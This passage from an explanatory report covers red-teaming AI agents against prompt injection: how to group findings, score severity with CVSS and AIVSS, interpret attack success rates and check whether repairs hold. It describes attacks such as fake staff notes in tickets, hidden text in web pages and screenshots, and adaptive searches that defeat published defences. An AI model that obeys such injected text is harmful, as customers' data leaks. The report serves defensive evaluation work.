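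Techniques also don't correspond one-to-one with vulnerabilities. Lambda's *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living* describes how the company grouped 1,433 winning attacks from a competition it ran. The persuasion technique behind a fake executive approval on an expenses agent also worked on an agent that reorders stock, where it inflated an order fifty-fold. A team that sorted those successes by application would have counted one technique twice. Different techniques can also exploit the same vulnerability. In the shop's log, one group of attacks posed as staff notes and another claimed that the delivery question had already been answered, but both got data out through the same unrestricted lookup tool.

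The shop can handle this by labelling each success with both the technique and the weakness that let it cause harm, then listing findings by weakness. As a practical test, two successes can be merged if the narrowest repair that stops one also stops the other. The repair has to be the narrowest because switching the agent off would stop every attack and merge the whole log into one finding. If the team can't tell, it should keep the two apart for now, because a wrong merge can hide a vulnerability that is still open after the team marks the finding closed, while splitting one vulnerability into two wastes some effort.

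### Where the fault lies

The attack on the shop's agent needed both a model that could be persuaded and a lookup tool with too much access. A finding should identify the faulty part, partly because that determines who has to fix it. The fault may be in the model's behaviour, in the agent's permissions and secrets, or in the ordinary software around it.

Many of the damaging ones aren't in the model at all. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* reports on six months in which the company's AI red team attacked a range of agents, from coding tools to always-on assistants. When an agent proved exploitable, the testers typically met the same four failures:

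- **No access control on the agent.** Several agents held the credentials of individual users but would answer any authorised user on the internal network. This is a permissions fault.
- **Tools that can run arbitrary code.** Some agents had a general command tool. Others could only write files, but that was enough if another program later ran what they had written. The fault lies in the tools, which are ordinary software.
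- **No limits on outbound network connections.** An attacker could send data out, or connect directly to the machine and stop working through the agent. This is a permissions fault in the network around the agent.
- **Secrets in plain text.** Passwords and access tokens sat where the agent could read them.

Testers usually got in by exploiting the model's behaviour, and often an agent cooperated just because they claimed to be administrators or to be debugging it. The four failures determined how much they gained from that cooperation. These failures also interact, so a team that fixes one may still have a leak. With outbound limits in place, NVIDIA's testers had to do everything through the agent, which was slower and less reliable, but they could still get it to reveal secrets in the chat window.

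Some software faults, like the one in McKinsey's Lilli, don't involve the model. Eykholt and colleagues tested a second product, a platform for building agents, which had a debugging screen where users could run their own tools. Code entered there ran on the company's servers without passing through the model, so training the model to refuse would not have helped.

The location of the fault also affects how to read the success rate. The shop's lookup tool returns any customer's record on every request. The 30% comes entirely from the model, which follows the hostile passage in only some runs. If the shop switches to a more resistant model and the rate drops to 2%, the permissions fault is unchanged, and the next technique that works on the model will expose the same 80,000 records. Recording F-09 and F-14 separately keeps an improvement in one from being mistaken for a repair of the other.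 By the same principle, the GitHub agent would need at least four entries: the model trusted text in bug reports, the command filter was weak, the host could connect to outside servers, and it could reach other repositories.

### What a severity score contains

Once the shop has a list of distinct findings, it can rank them. The usual tool is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which the US non-profit FIRST maintains. In version 4.0, an analyst answers eleven questions to get a base score. Five cover the attack itself: where the attacker has to be, how complex the attack is, whether it depends on special conditions, what privileges it needs, and whether a user has to do something. The other six cover how badly the attack damages confidentiality, integrity and availability, both in the vulnerable system and in systems beyond it.

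The score, which lies between 0 and 10, depends on the combination of answers rather than their average. A calculator packaged by Debian, the Linux distribution, sorts the answers into six groups and gives each group a level. The combination of levels determines the score's range, and the individual answers then adjust the score slightly. Two of the groups cover whether attackers are already exploiting the vulnerability and how much the organisation needs to protect the affected system. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* explains that a base score assumes the worst for both until someone supplies better information.

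For F-14, the attacker can be anywhere on the internet and needs no account, special skill or action from a user. With the agent and its customer database treated as one system, the loss of confidentiality is high and there is no other impact. The resulting score is 8.7, which is in the High band (7.0 to 8.9).

The calculation has no input for the attack's success rate of 18 runs out of 60. The closest input is Attack Requirements, which covers whether the attack depends on special conditions. Sysdig, a security company, gives the example of a race condition, where an attack works only if events happen in the right order. But the only possible answers are "none" and "present". Answering "present" for F-14 lowers its score from 8.7 to 8.2, whether the attack works half the time or once in a thousand runs. Analysts could also reasonably disagree about whether a model's variable output counts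 as a special condition. Rapid7 (2023) warns more generally that a base score measures severity and shouldn't be used alone to assess risk.

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes security guidance, has adapted CVSS for agents. Its system is called AIVSS. According to Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, version 0.8 came out in March 2026, and Spektion, a security vendor, still gave that as the current version in the middle of the year. OWASP starts from the idea that an agent's abilities make an ordinary flaw more dangerous, so the formula takes the CVSS base score and fills in part of the gap between it and 10:

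AIVSS = [*B* + (10 − *B*) × (*F* ÷ 10) × *T*] × *M*

Here *B* is the CVSS 4.0 base score. *F* is the sum of ten factors, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1: autonomy, tools, reliance on natural language, use of context, unpredictability, opacity, memory, changing identity, work with other agents, and self-modification. *T* is 1 if attackers are using the vulnerability, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists, and 0.5 if the vulnerability is only theoretical. *M* is 1 with weak or no safeguards, 0.83 with partial ones and 0.67 with strong ones.

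The shop's agent gets one point each for acting without approval, taking instructions in natural language and behaving unpredictably. It gets half a point each for tools, context, opacity and memory, and nothing for the remaining factors, so *F* is 5. With a working demonstration and no effective safeguards, the score is 8.7 + 1.3 × 0.5 × 0.97, which rounds to 9.3. This moves the finding from High to Critical.

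The formula also has no place for the measured success rate, although OWASP's document says that assessments of agents need to shift from exploitability to probability. Unpredictability can only raise the score. If the shop's agent behaved identically every time and obeyed the hostile passage in every run, *F* would drop to 4 and the finding would score 9.2, slightly less than it does now, even though the attack currently fails in 70% of runs.

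A single judgement about safeguards has a much larger effect. If the assessor called them strong, F-14 would fall from 9.3 to 6.3, and no finding with strong safeguards can score above 6.7, which is Medium. OWASP describes the 0.67 multiplier as provisional and wants assessors to demonstrate that safeguards work before claiming the reduction. Anyone reading an AIVSS score should ask which value of *M* was used and what tests support it.

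The formula also compresses scores at the top of the scale. The first six of OWASP's worked examples have CVSS base scores from 5.8 to 9.4, in the Medium, High and Critical bands. Their AIVSS scores run from 8.9 to 10.0, and five of the six are Critical. OWASP picked these examples to illustrate serious risks, so scores on a real list might vary more. But OWASP also advises users to treat scores within a band as equivalent, so a team with eleven Critical findings out of twelve would learn little about which to repair first. OWASP advises against averaging scores too, since the difference between 5 and 6 doesn't represent the same amount of harm as the difference between 9 and 10.

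The shop can still use either score to compare consequences, as long as it records the success rate beside the score. It shouldn't multiply the two, because a low success rate offers little protection against someone who can send another ticket for free.

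## Measuring how far an attacker gets: success rates, attempts and attacker strength

For F-14, the shop sent the same ticket 60 times, and the attack succeeded 18 times. That success rate shows how reliably one attack works. Someone who wanted the customer list would try a different ticket if the first reply contained nothing useful. How far they got would depend on how many tickets they sent, how good they were at rewriting them, and how much they knew about the agent.

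The usual measure is the attack success rate, which is the share of either attack attempts or test scenarios in which the attacker reached the forbidden outcome. These two shares can differ so much that a percentage is hard to interpret without knowing which one it is.

### Three ways to count the same attacks

A scenario is one task in one environment with one forbidden outcome. A delivery question used to extract another customer's address is one scenario, and the same question used to trigger a false refund is another. If a tester makes 20 attempts in each of 10 scenarios and 20 of the 200 succeed, the success rate per attempt is 10%.

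The rate per scenario depends on where those 20 successes fell. If 18 were in one scenario and 2 in another, the attacker succeeded in 2 of the 10 scenarios, or 20%. If every scenario had 2 successes, the rate is 100%. An engineer who saw only the 10% could not tell whether the agent fails mostly in one scenario or occasionally in all of them.

The third measure is success within *k* attempts, the chance that an attacker given *k* tries at a scenario succeeds at least once, averaged over the scenarios. Testers can estimate it from the same log. If *c* of the *n* attempts at a scenario succeeded, then *k* attempts picked at random from those *n* include a success with probability 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) ÷ C(*n*, *k*), where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. For five attempts, the average is 14% for the agent with one big hole and 45% for the other.

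Which measure matters depends on the attack. An attacker who sends one message to every user of a mail assistant can expect to hijack roughly the share of assistants given by the success rate per attempt. An attacker targeting a particular company can keep trying, so the success rate within *k* attempts is more relevant, where *k* is the number of tries they could make before they gave up or somebody noticed. The success rate per scenario shows how many of the tested goals were reachable, but it rises with the number of attempts, so it is meaningless unless that number is reported too.

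Success rates per attempt and per scenario can rank two agents in opposite orders. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, one model with two sets of safeguards, describes a test in which the agent operated a graphical interface. An automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios. It succeeded twice against Fable 5.1, in two different scenarios, and five times against Claude Opus 5, all in the same scenario. Fable 5.1 did better per attempt (0.07% against 0.18%) but worse per scenario (two against one). Anthropic treats the difference as noise, which seems right with so few successes. The 2,800 attempts make the test look larger than it was, since they covered only 14 scenarios.

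### Why a hundred attempts gain less than expected

The earlier estimate for repeated emails to the mail assistant assumed that each attempt succeeds independently with the same probability *p*, so the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. Published results show that this assumption can be badly wrong.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 with results from Gray Swan, a company that runs public attack competitions. Gray Swan took attacks that expert participants had refined against leading models and kept those that worked on several models. The success rate was 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after a hundred. From the 4.7%, the formula for independent attempts predicts 38% after ten and 99% after a hundred. The prediction for ten attempts is fairly close, but the one for a hundred is far too high, because every attempt failed in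 more than a third of the scenarios.

This pattern would appear if the scenarios differed in difficulty. In an easy scenario, an early attempt works and the remaining ones add nothing. In a very hard one, even the hundredth attempt will probably fail. The 4.7% average doesn't describe either kind of scenario. The table compares the reported figures with three simple assumptions.

| Assumed success rate per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
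|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.7% in every scenario | 4.7% | 38% | 99% | 100% |
| 7.5% in 63% of scenarios, zero in the rest | 4.7% | 34% | 63% | 63% |
| 8.5% in 54% of scenarios, 0.2% in the rest | 4.7% | 33% | 62% | 94% |
| Reported for Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% | 63% | not reported |

Both uneven assumptions fit well, but they lead to very different predictions for later attempts. Under one, an attacker who has failed a hundred times has little to gain from continuing, while under the other, a persistent attacker eventually succeeds in almost every scenario. The first three columns can't show which is closer to the truth, so a team that expects attackers to make a thousand attempts has to test with about a thousand rather than extrapolate from a hundred.

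Unequal difficulty may not be the whole explanation. If the fortieth attempt is a light rewording of the thirty-ninth, it will tend to fail for the same reason. An attacker using a fixed collection of attacks can also run out of good ones.

The formula does even worse on another test of Opus 4.5, in which an automated attacker tried to hijack the model during coding tasks. Without extended thinking, a mode in which the model reasons at length before acting, a single attempt succeeded 0.7% of the time. From that rate, the formula predicts a 75% chance of success within 200 attempts, but Anthropic reported 17.5%. With extended thinking, a single attempt succeeded 0.3% of the time, and the formula predicts 45% within 200 attempts, but Anthropic reported 10.0%.

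These errors are all overestimates, because unequal difficulty always makes the formula overstate how often a persistent attacker succeeds. Learning from each failure has the opposite effect, since the attacker's later attempts are then better than the early ones. A low success rate on the first attempt is therefore weak reassurance against an attacker who is still learning how the agent behaves.

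An attacker's success rate also depends on the agent's settings. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) ran 100 harmful prompts at different settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. The average success rate for a single try stayed mostly flat except at the highest temperatures, but the rates for individual prompts changed a great deal. With little randomness, a prompt that fails once will usually fail again, so retrying gains the attacker almost nothing. With more randomness, some of those prompts occasionally succeed, so an attacker can get through by resending them. Two configurations could therefore have the same success rate for one attempt but very different rates for a hundred.

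### The same scenarios with a stronger attacker

The attack budget includes the number of attempts and the time, skill and knowledge that the test allows the attacker. Testers define the attacker by stating this budget, which answers Herley's complaint that nobody can define "a sufficiently motivated attacker". The September 2026 card shows the effect of changing one part of the budget while the number of attempts stays the same.

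Gray Swan's automated attack tool, Shade, combines search, reinforcement learning and ideas from human testers. The company trained it on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it unchanged on newer models in the same scenarios, with 200 attempts per scenario. Against Opus 5 with thinking turned on, 2.68% of attempts succeeded. Gray Swan then built a stronger version, trained for longer and on more varied attacks. Against the same model, with the same scenarios and number of attempts, 90.93% of attempts succeeded.

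Anthropic also ran both attackers with an extra safeguard in place, called prompt injection probes. The probes inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it and flag text that looks like an injected instruction. The table gives the share of successful attempts, followed by the number of scenarios with at least one success. All four models had thinking turned on.

| Model | Older attacker | Stronger attacker | Older attacker, with probes | Stronger attacker, with probes |
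|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% (31 of 40) | 56.87% (38 of 40) | 2.05% (18 of 40) | 12.80% (36 of 40) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% (31 of 40) | 86.87% (40 of 40) | 2.42% (20 of 40) | 34.09% (39 of 40) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% (27 of 40) | 90.93% (40 of 40) | 0.39% (11 of 40) | 18.21% (40 of 40) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% (7 of 40) | 19.47% (36 of 40) | 0.09% (5 of 40) | 15.76% (35 of 40) |

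The stronger attacker changed the models' ranking as well as their scores, which shows that a weak test can rank models incorrectly. Opus 5 looked more than three times as resistant as either Fable model against the older attacker, but it was the least resistant of the four models against the stronger one. Part of the difference between models comes from a separate filter that passed some requests to an older Claude model. Even so, a buyer who relied on the older attacker's results would have chosen badly if the real attackers resembled the stronger one.

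The effect of thinking reversed in a similar way. Opus 5 did slightly better with thinking than without it against the older attacker (2.68% vs. 3.61%), but slightly worse against the stronger one (90.93% vs. 84.94%). A team could draw opposite conclusions about thinking depending on which attacker it used.

The probes cut the stronger attacker's success rate per attempt against Opus 5 from about nine in ten to fewer than one in five, but the attacker still got through at least once in all 40 scenarios. The probes are therefore a substantial obstacle to someone who gets one chance at each victim, such as the author of a poisoned web page, but in this test they never stopped an attacker with 200 chances at one victim. For Sonnet 5, the rate per attempt fell only from 19.47% to 15.76%. Perhaps the attacks subtle enough to fool Sonnet 5 were also subtle enough to pass the probes, though the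 figures alone can't show that.

Anthropic argues that these tests give the attacker unrealistic advantages. Gray Swan optimised the tool on the test scenarios and allowed it many attempts. Real attackers usually don't know the details of the system, and each failed attempt makes them more likely to be detected. Anthropic therefore regards the stronger version as a useful stress test and doesn't expect real attackers to do as well.

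The argument is reasonable, but how far it applies depends on the product. Anyone can install a popular coding agent and practise on their own copy, where the eventual victim won't see the failures. By the time they target someone else's project, they may need only one attempt. The shop's agent runs only on the shop's servers, so an attacker has to practise on the live agent, and every failed ticket leaves a trace that staff could notice if they looked. The shop therefore has more reason than the maker of a coding tool to discount the 90.93%.

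The older attacker was also at a disadvantage because Gray Swan trained it on earlier models. Somebody who trained an attacker directly against Opus 5 might have done better. The 2.68% is only what one particular tool achieved, and the stronger version did far better.

Replacing human attackers with an automated one can have a similarly large effect. OpenAI built an automated attacker called GPT-Red and compared it with human testers on indirect prompt injection against GPT-5.1. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and the humans in 13%. OpenAI ran the comparison itself, on its own copy of a competition environment. Even allowing for that, an organisation with only the human results would have missed most of the scenarios an attacker could break.

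On the defending side, the attack success rate depends on the whole agent, not just its model. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6, which withstood all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking, the first attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. The coding result therefore gives a developer no evidence about an agent that uses the same model to control a desktop.

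### Fixed sets, trained attackers, competitions and bounties

A team can rarely choose its attacker as freely as Gray Swan did. More often it has to interpret results from existing tests, and the type of test determines the kind of attacker.

The easiest type to run is a fixed set of known attacks, which testers replay against each new version of an agent. Because the attacks never change, a worse score suggests that the agent has. But developers train new models to resist old attacks, so these sets become less informative over time. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for an August update to that model family, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 100% of a set of known attacks that arrive through connectors, the links between a model and services such as email. An earlier model had also scored 100%, so the test could no longer show improvement. A month later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*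 (2026) announced that the company had retired its connector test for that reason.

Results were worse against an adaptive attacker. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports figures that OpenAI added to the model's card that summer. Direct attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol about 0.05% of the time. Indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, and 3.32% and 2.94% against two other versions, Terra and Luna. The perfect connector score came from a later release of Sol, so the two tests aren't strictly comparable. Still, a model that withstands every old attack may well fail against about one in 27 new ones.

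The gap between direct and indirect attacks is also easy to misuse, because the relevant rate depends on how the agent is deployed. Indirect attacks on Sol succeeded 3.77% of the time, about 75 times the 0.05% rate for direct attacks. The indirect rate is the relevant one for the mail assistant. The direct rate would be more useful to a company whose main concern is its own customers trying to override a chatbot's instructions.

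Benchmarks built from competitions fall between fixed sets and live attackers. For its indirect prompt injection benchmark, Gray Swan collected attacks from its public competitions, removed duplicates and kept the ones that worked across many models. The version in the September card has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. These are much harder to resist than a list copied from the web, because people invented them while trying to beat current models. However, once selected, the attacks don't adapt to the agent's behavior. On this benchmark, which covers several kinds of task, attacks succeeded against Opus 5 within 15 attempts in 4.8% of cases. That is a strong result, but a surprising one given that the stronger Shade attacker succeeded in 90.93% of single attempts in coding.

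A benchmark's contents can also change while its name stays the same. In July, The Decoder reported attack success rates within 15 attempts of 2.0% for Opus 5 and 2.8% for Fable 5. In the September card, the rates were 4.8% and 6.5%. Anthropic had meanwhile added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its report and begun testing with its rerouting filter on, so the increases don't necessarily mean that either model got worse.

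In public competitions, many people with different ideas attack the same agents. *How vulnerable are AI agents to indirect prompt injections?* (Dziemian and colleagues, 2026) describes the kind of contest that the September benchmark draws on. In it, 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for the most resistant model to 8.5% for the least resistant.

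Those percentages are hard to interpret as a level of risk because they average over very different kinds of attempts. Some come from beginners copying an old trick, and others from experts sending messages they expect to fail, just to learn how the agent reacts. Someone who finds a working attack may then use it on every model in the contest. It is more informative that attackers succeeded against even the best model. If participants had spread their attempts evenly, each model would have faced about 21,000, and 0.5% of that is still around a hundred successful attacks. Competitions also produce techniques that no automated tool was trained to try, which is presumably why Gray Swan turns the results into benchmarks.

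In a live bug bounty, a company pays outsiders who find and report vulnerabilities in the product it is running. The attackers face the real permissions, filters and monitoring, and they aren't limited to a list of scenarios, so a bounty can find weaknesses in parts of the system that a benchmark leaves out. It normally can't provide an attack success rate, because people report only the attempts that worked. Three reports in a month might come from ten attempts or ten thousand. If no reports arrive, the agent could be hard to attack, or the reward could be too small to interest skilled attackers.

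The shop will get the most from these tests by combining them. It can replay a fixed set after every change, since that costs almost nothing, and run an adaptive attacker before a release. A bounty makes sense only once the agent is live and someone has time to handle the reports.

### When two success rates can be compared

The measured improvement from one model to another can vary widely between tests. OpenAI reports that resistance to indirect attacks by its own automated attacker rose from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.79% for GPT-6 Astra, so the failure rate fell about eighteenfold, from 3.77% to 0.21%. On Gray Swan's benchmark, the chance of a successful attack within 15 attempts fell about threefold, from 27.0% to 8.5%.

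Both results can be accurate. The first counts single queries, while the second gives the attacker 15 tries. OpenAI had also trained Astra against an automated attacker from the same GPT-Red programme that supplied the internal test, so Astra had practised on something similar to the test. OpenAI's own figures can't show how much of the difference between the results this explains. Any claim about how much more secure Astra is than Sol therefore needs to specify the attacker.

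Chouldechova and colleagues argue that before comparing two attack success rates, a reader needs to check that they estimate comparable things. Suppose one attack method succeeds 65% of the time in a test and another succeeds 40% of the time. People who quote such numbers usually want to say that the first method is better, or that one system is safer than another. That is a claim about attacks beyond those in the test, and the measured rates are only estimates of the underlying quantities.

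The researchers use a medical trial to explain how comparisons can go wrong. Suppose 65% of patients on a new drug survive, compared with 40% on the old one. If the first figure covers two years and the second covers three, the comparison is invalid, and adding more patients would not fix it. Medical researchers would notice this immediately, but the equivalent mistake is common in attack testing. For example, one paper counts a success if any of several attempts works, while another allows only one attempt.

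They set out two conditions that together are enough to make a comparison meaningful. The first, conceptual coherence, requires that it makes sense to compare the underlying quantities. To check this, they break a test into its criteria for success, the range of goals the attacker might pursue, and the conditions of the attack, such as the attacker's resources and information. The second, measurement validity, requires that each test measures the quantity it is meant to measure.

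Failures of the second kind can be mundane. Gray Swan discovered that some runs in earlier Claude cards were labeled "without thinking" although the models had been thinking, because a default setting had changed. The counts were correct, but for a different setting than the label described. The program or person that decides whether an attack succeeded can also make mistakes. In a browser test of Opus 4.5, Anthropic used a second model as the grader and found that it almost never missed a real success but sometimes counted a failed attack as a success. Such errors make an agent look weaker than it is, which is tolerable when deciding whether to release it. They are a problem when comparing agents if the grader misjudges one agent's replies more often than another's.

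Statistical tests don't detect these faults. A confidence interval shows how much a rate might vary if the testers repeated the same procedure, but repeating a biased procedure makes the estimate more precise without removing the bias.

The September card compares models from different companies on Gray Swan's benchmark. Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded within 15 attempts in 1.0% of cases. The rate was 9.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another company, and between 24% and 53% for most of the others. Anthropic concludes that its models are substantially more robust than other leading models.

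The results are mostly comparable, because the success figures all refer to the same numbers of attempts and every model except Qwen 3.8 faced the same scenarios. Gray Swan didn't test Qwen 3.8 on graphical interfaces, which were Fable 5.1's weakest area, with an attack success rate of 4.1% against 0.3% in coding and zero in tool use. Leaving them out could make Qwen's average look better than it should.

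The test conditions also differed between models. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without Anthropic's special protections against prompt injection, but with its general blocking filters. As far as Anthropic knows, Gray Swan tested the other models through their public services, which may or may not add protections. The comparison understates Claude's advantage if they do, but if they don't, Claude had filters that the other models lacked. Differences in score may therefore reflect safeguards as well as the models themselves.

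Models that were targets in the competitions usually do worse on the benchmark, since participants tailored their attacks to them. Anthropic therefore left those models out, which removes the most direct bias. A subtler bias may remain, because an attack tailored to one model could also work well against its successor from the same company, and participants may not have attacked every company's older models equally hard.

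None of this seems enough to explain the whole gap between 1.0% and 24%. Chouldechova and colleagues offer conditions that are sufficient for a sound comparison, but a comparison that falls somewhat short of them can still be informative if the gap is large. The evidence supports the claim that Fable 5.1 resisted this collection of attacks much better than most of its rivals did, but not the wider claim that a company can make its agent many times safer by switching to Fable 5.1. In coding scenarios, the stronger Shade attacker succeeded in 56.87% of attempts against Fable 5.1, and Anthropic's tests with that attacker covered only Claude models. The gap between Opus 5 and Fable 5 did not persist against a stronger attacker, and the gap between companies might not either.

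OpenAI's card gives Astra's rate within 15 attempts as 8.5% on a nearly identical set of 1,810 attacks, compared with 1.0% for Fable 5.1. The tests are similar enough to suggest that Fable 5.1 did better on these attacks, but not to show by how much, because OpenAI tested a version of Astra with its safeguards on, while Anthropic switched off its protections against prompt injection. If the safeguards helped Astra, the difference between the models themselves is larger than the difference between these two rates.

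A team choosing a model can avoid most of these difficulties by running its own comparison. The shop could put each candidate into its support agent with the same instructions, tools and filters, use the same scenarios and number of attempts, and apply the same check to outgoing emails. It is harder to give both models an equally strong attacker. If the tester spends a week tuning tickets against the first model and then replays them on the second, the second will probably look better because the tickets weren't tuned against it. It would be fairer for the tester to spend a week tuning tickets against each model.

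The shop also needs to record the result in enough detail that someone can repeat the test next year. "Attack success rate: 4%" would not be enough. The entry might say that a tester who had read the system prompt made 50 attempts in each of 12 scenarios, rewriting the ticket after each failure, and obtained another customer's data in 3 of them with the incoming-mail filter on. It would also list the number of successes in each scenario, to show whether they were spread out or came from a single weakness.

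## Deciding whether a vulnerability is closed

The shop's engineers respond to F-14 with a filter that looks for fake staff notes in tickets and attachments. They resend the original ticket 20 times, no address leaks, and they ask to mark the finding closed. Closing it means claiming that attackers can no longer get another customer's data this way. The filter may well have stopped the original ticket, but attackers can send a different one.

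A test that could support the claim has five steps:

1. Replay the original attack often enough that luck is an unlikely explanation for a clean result.
2. Try variants of the same technique, with different wording, formats and entry points.
3. Let an adaptive attacker who knows about the repair work against it.
4. Check that the agent still completes ordinary tasks.
5. Keep the attacks as a regression test, which the team reruns whenever the agent changes.

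Replays come first because they cost less than a week of a skilled tester's time, which would be wasted if the original ticket still worked.

### How many clean replays are enough

A run of clean replays can be luck. If an attack still succeeds with probability *p*, then *n* independent replays all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A team that fixed nothing would therefore get 20 clean replays in a row about 1.2% of the time if the attack worked 20% of the time, and about 54% of the time if it worked 3% of the time.

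| Success rate before the repair | Chance that 20 replays all fail with no repair | Clean replays needed to bring that chance below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.1% | 9 |
| 20% | 1.2% | 14 |
| 10% | 12% | 29 |
| 3% | 54% | 99 |
| 1% | 82% | 299 |

For low rates, the number of replays needed is roughly 3 ÷ *p*.

F-14 worked in 30% of runs before the filter was added, so the engineers' 20 clean replays are good evidence that the filter lowered that rate but poor evidence that it lowered it enough. If the filter cut the rate to 3%, 20 replays would all be clean 54% of the time, and 60 would all be clean 16% of the time. The shop should therefore choose the number of replays from the lowest rate that would still worry it, whatever the old rate was. An attacker can freely submit many tickets, so even a 1% rate would matter here, and ruling that out with 95% confidence takes 299 clean runs.

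The old rate is also only an estimate. A tester who saw 2 successes in 60 runs would record 3%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 11%. If it is close to 1%, planning for 3% would give too few replays.

On a long list of findings, some useless repairs will pass by luck. If a team tests 12 repairs to the 5% standard and none of them has any effect, the chance that at least one passes is 46%.

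All of this assumes that the replays are independent, which they aren't if the team has turned the model's randomness down to nearly zero. Running the same attack against the old version at the same time also helps. If the attack now fails there too, something other than the repair has changed, such as the vendor's model or the test data, and the clean replays of the new version aren't evidence that the filter works.

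### Variants, and the repairs to Comet

Engineers who have seen only one ticket tend to build a repair that fits only that ticket. The shop's log holds 212 successful attacks under F-14, which use two techniques. The tester could give the engineers the attacks that pose as staff notes and hold back the ones that claim the delivery question has already been answered. If the filter stops only the attacks the engineers saw, it recognizes some of the wording but the weakness is still there. The tester should also try variants in other languages and variants that reach the agent by other routes, including the body of the email, text inside an image, and anything the agent stores in memory and reads later.

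Perplexity's repairs to Comet, its AI browser, show how quickly a finding can close and reopen. *Agentic Browser Security*, by Chaikin and Kaul Sahib, describes how text hidden in a Reddit comment could take over a user's Perplexity account after the user asked Comet to summarise the page. Chaikin and Kaul Sahib work for Brave, which makes a rival browser, and reported the problem on 25 July 2025. Perplexity put in a first fix on 27 July, but Brave retested it the next day and found it incomplete. On 13 August, Brave's final test found that the vulnerability "appears to be patched", and Brave published the details a week later. It then added an update saying that further testing had shown Perplexity still hadn't fully mitigated this kind of attack.

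Two repairs looked complete but weren't, and Brave accepted the second for at least a week. Brave's timeline omits what the 13 August test included, how many attempts the testers made, and what later got through, so it's hard to tell whether they were unlucky or had tried too few variants. Brave also has a commercial interest in a competitor's faults, although here it was correcting its own statement.

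On 1 October, Brave reported another attack on Comet. In *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, Chaikin and Kaul Sahib hid faint text in an image, and Comet read the text when the user took a screenshot and asked about it. A filter on page text would not have caught this. They trace both this attack and the Reddit attack to the browser passing outside content to the model without separating it from the user's request. A team in Perplexity's position would do well to record that fault as a separate finding. Otherwise it can close both attacks without fixing their shared cause.

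According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*, OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from altering web addresses after a researcher used them to extract data, but the researcher then extracted data using addresses prepared in advance.

### An attacker who knows about the repair

Variants test whether a repair covers more than one example. An adaptive attacker is a harder test because the attacker also targets the repair itself. An adaptive attacker facing the shop's filter would look for a ticket that gets past it and contains instructions the model still follows.

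*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) measured how much difference this makes. The researchers, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, attacked 12 published defences. Three of them add protective wording to the prompt, three retrain the model, four use filters, and two run a hidden check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

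For most of the agent tests, the researchers used an automated search. One language model proposed attack texts, the software tried them on the defended agent, and a second model scored how close each had come to succeeding. The first model then used the best attempts as a starting point for the next round, up to a limit of 800 queries. The table compares the results with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent's model to those for a fixed attack that comes with AgentDojo.

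| Defence | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting (marks which text to trust) | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the user's request after outside text) | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| MELON (runs the agent twice and compares its tool calls) | 0% | 89% | 58% |
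| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 39% |

MELON and PIGuard would have passed any number of replays of the fixed attack. The retrained models did no better against the search. Meta SecAlign's published attack success rate was 2% on AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but the search raised it to 96%. Two other retrained defences, StruQ and Circuit Breakers, failed in every case the researchers tried. RPO, which adds optimised wording to the prompt to prevent jailbreaks, failed 98% of the time. Data Sentinel, the other defence with a hidden check, had a published miss rate of almost zero, but the researchers could redirect the model to a different task with over 80% accuracy.

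Replays are even less informative for GPT-5 Mini. The fixed attack never succeeded against it, with or without a defence, so a team could have installed any of the seven defences in the table, rerun the attack, seen 0%, and wrongly credited the defence. The adaptive search succeeded 75% of the time with no defence and between 47% and 81% with one.

Knowing how the repair works helps the attacker. MELON depends partly on the attacker not knowing what the model is told to do in the second run. The search got past MELON on a Llama model 76% of the time without that knowledge and 95% of the time with it. The shop's tester should get a description of the filter, and access to it if possible, because a repair that works only while attackers don't understand it will probably stop working.

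People did even better than the search. Nasr and colleagues ran a competition with over 500 participants, who didn't know which defences they might be facing. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both the people and the search attempted, while the search succeeded in 69%. This compares many people with a single run of a program, so it overstates any one tester's advantage. The best individual who tried all 29 succeeded in 75%.

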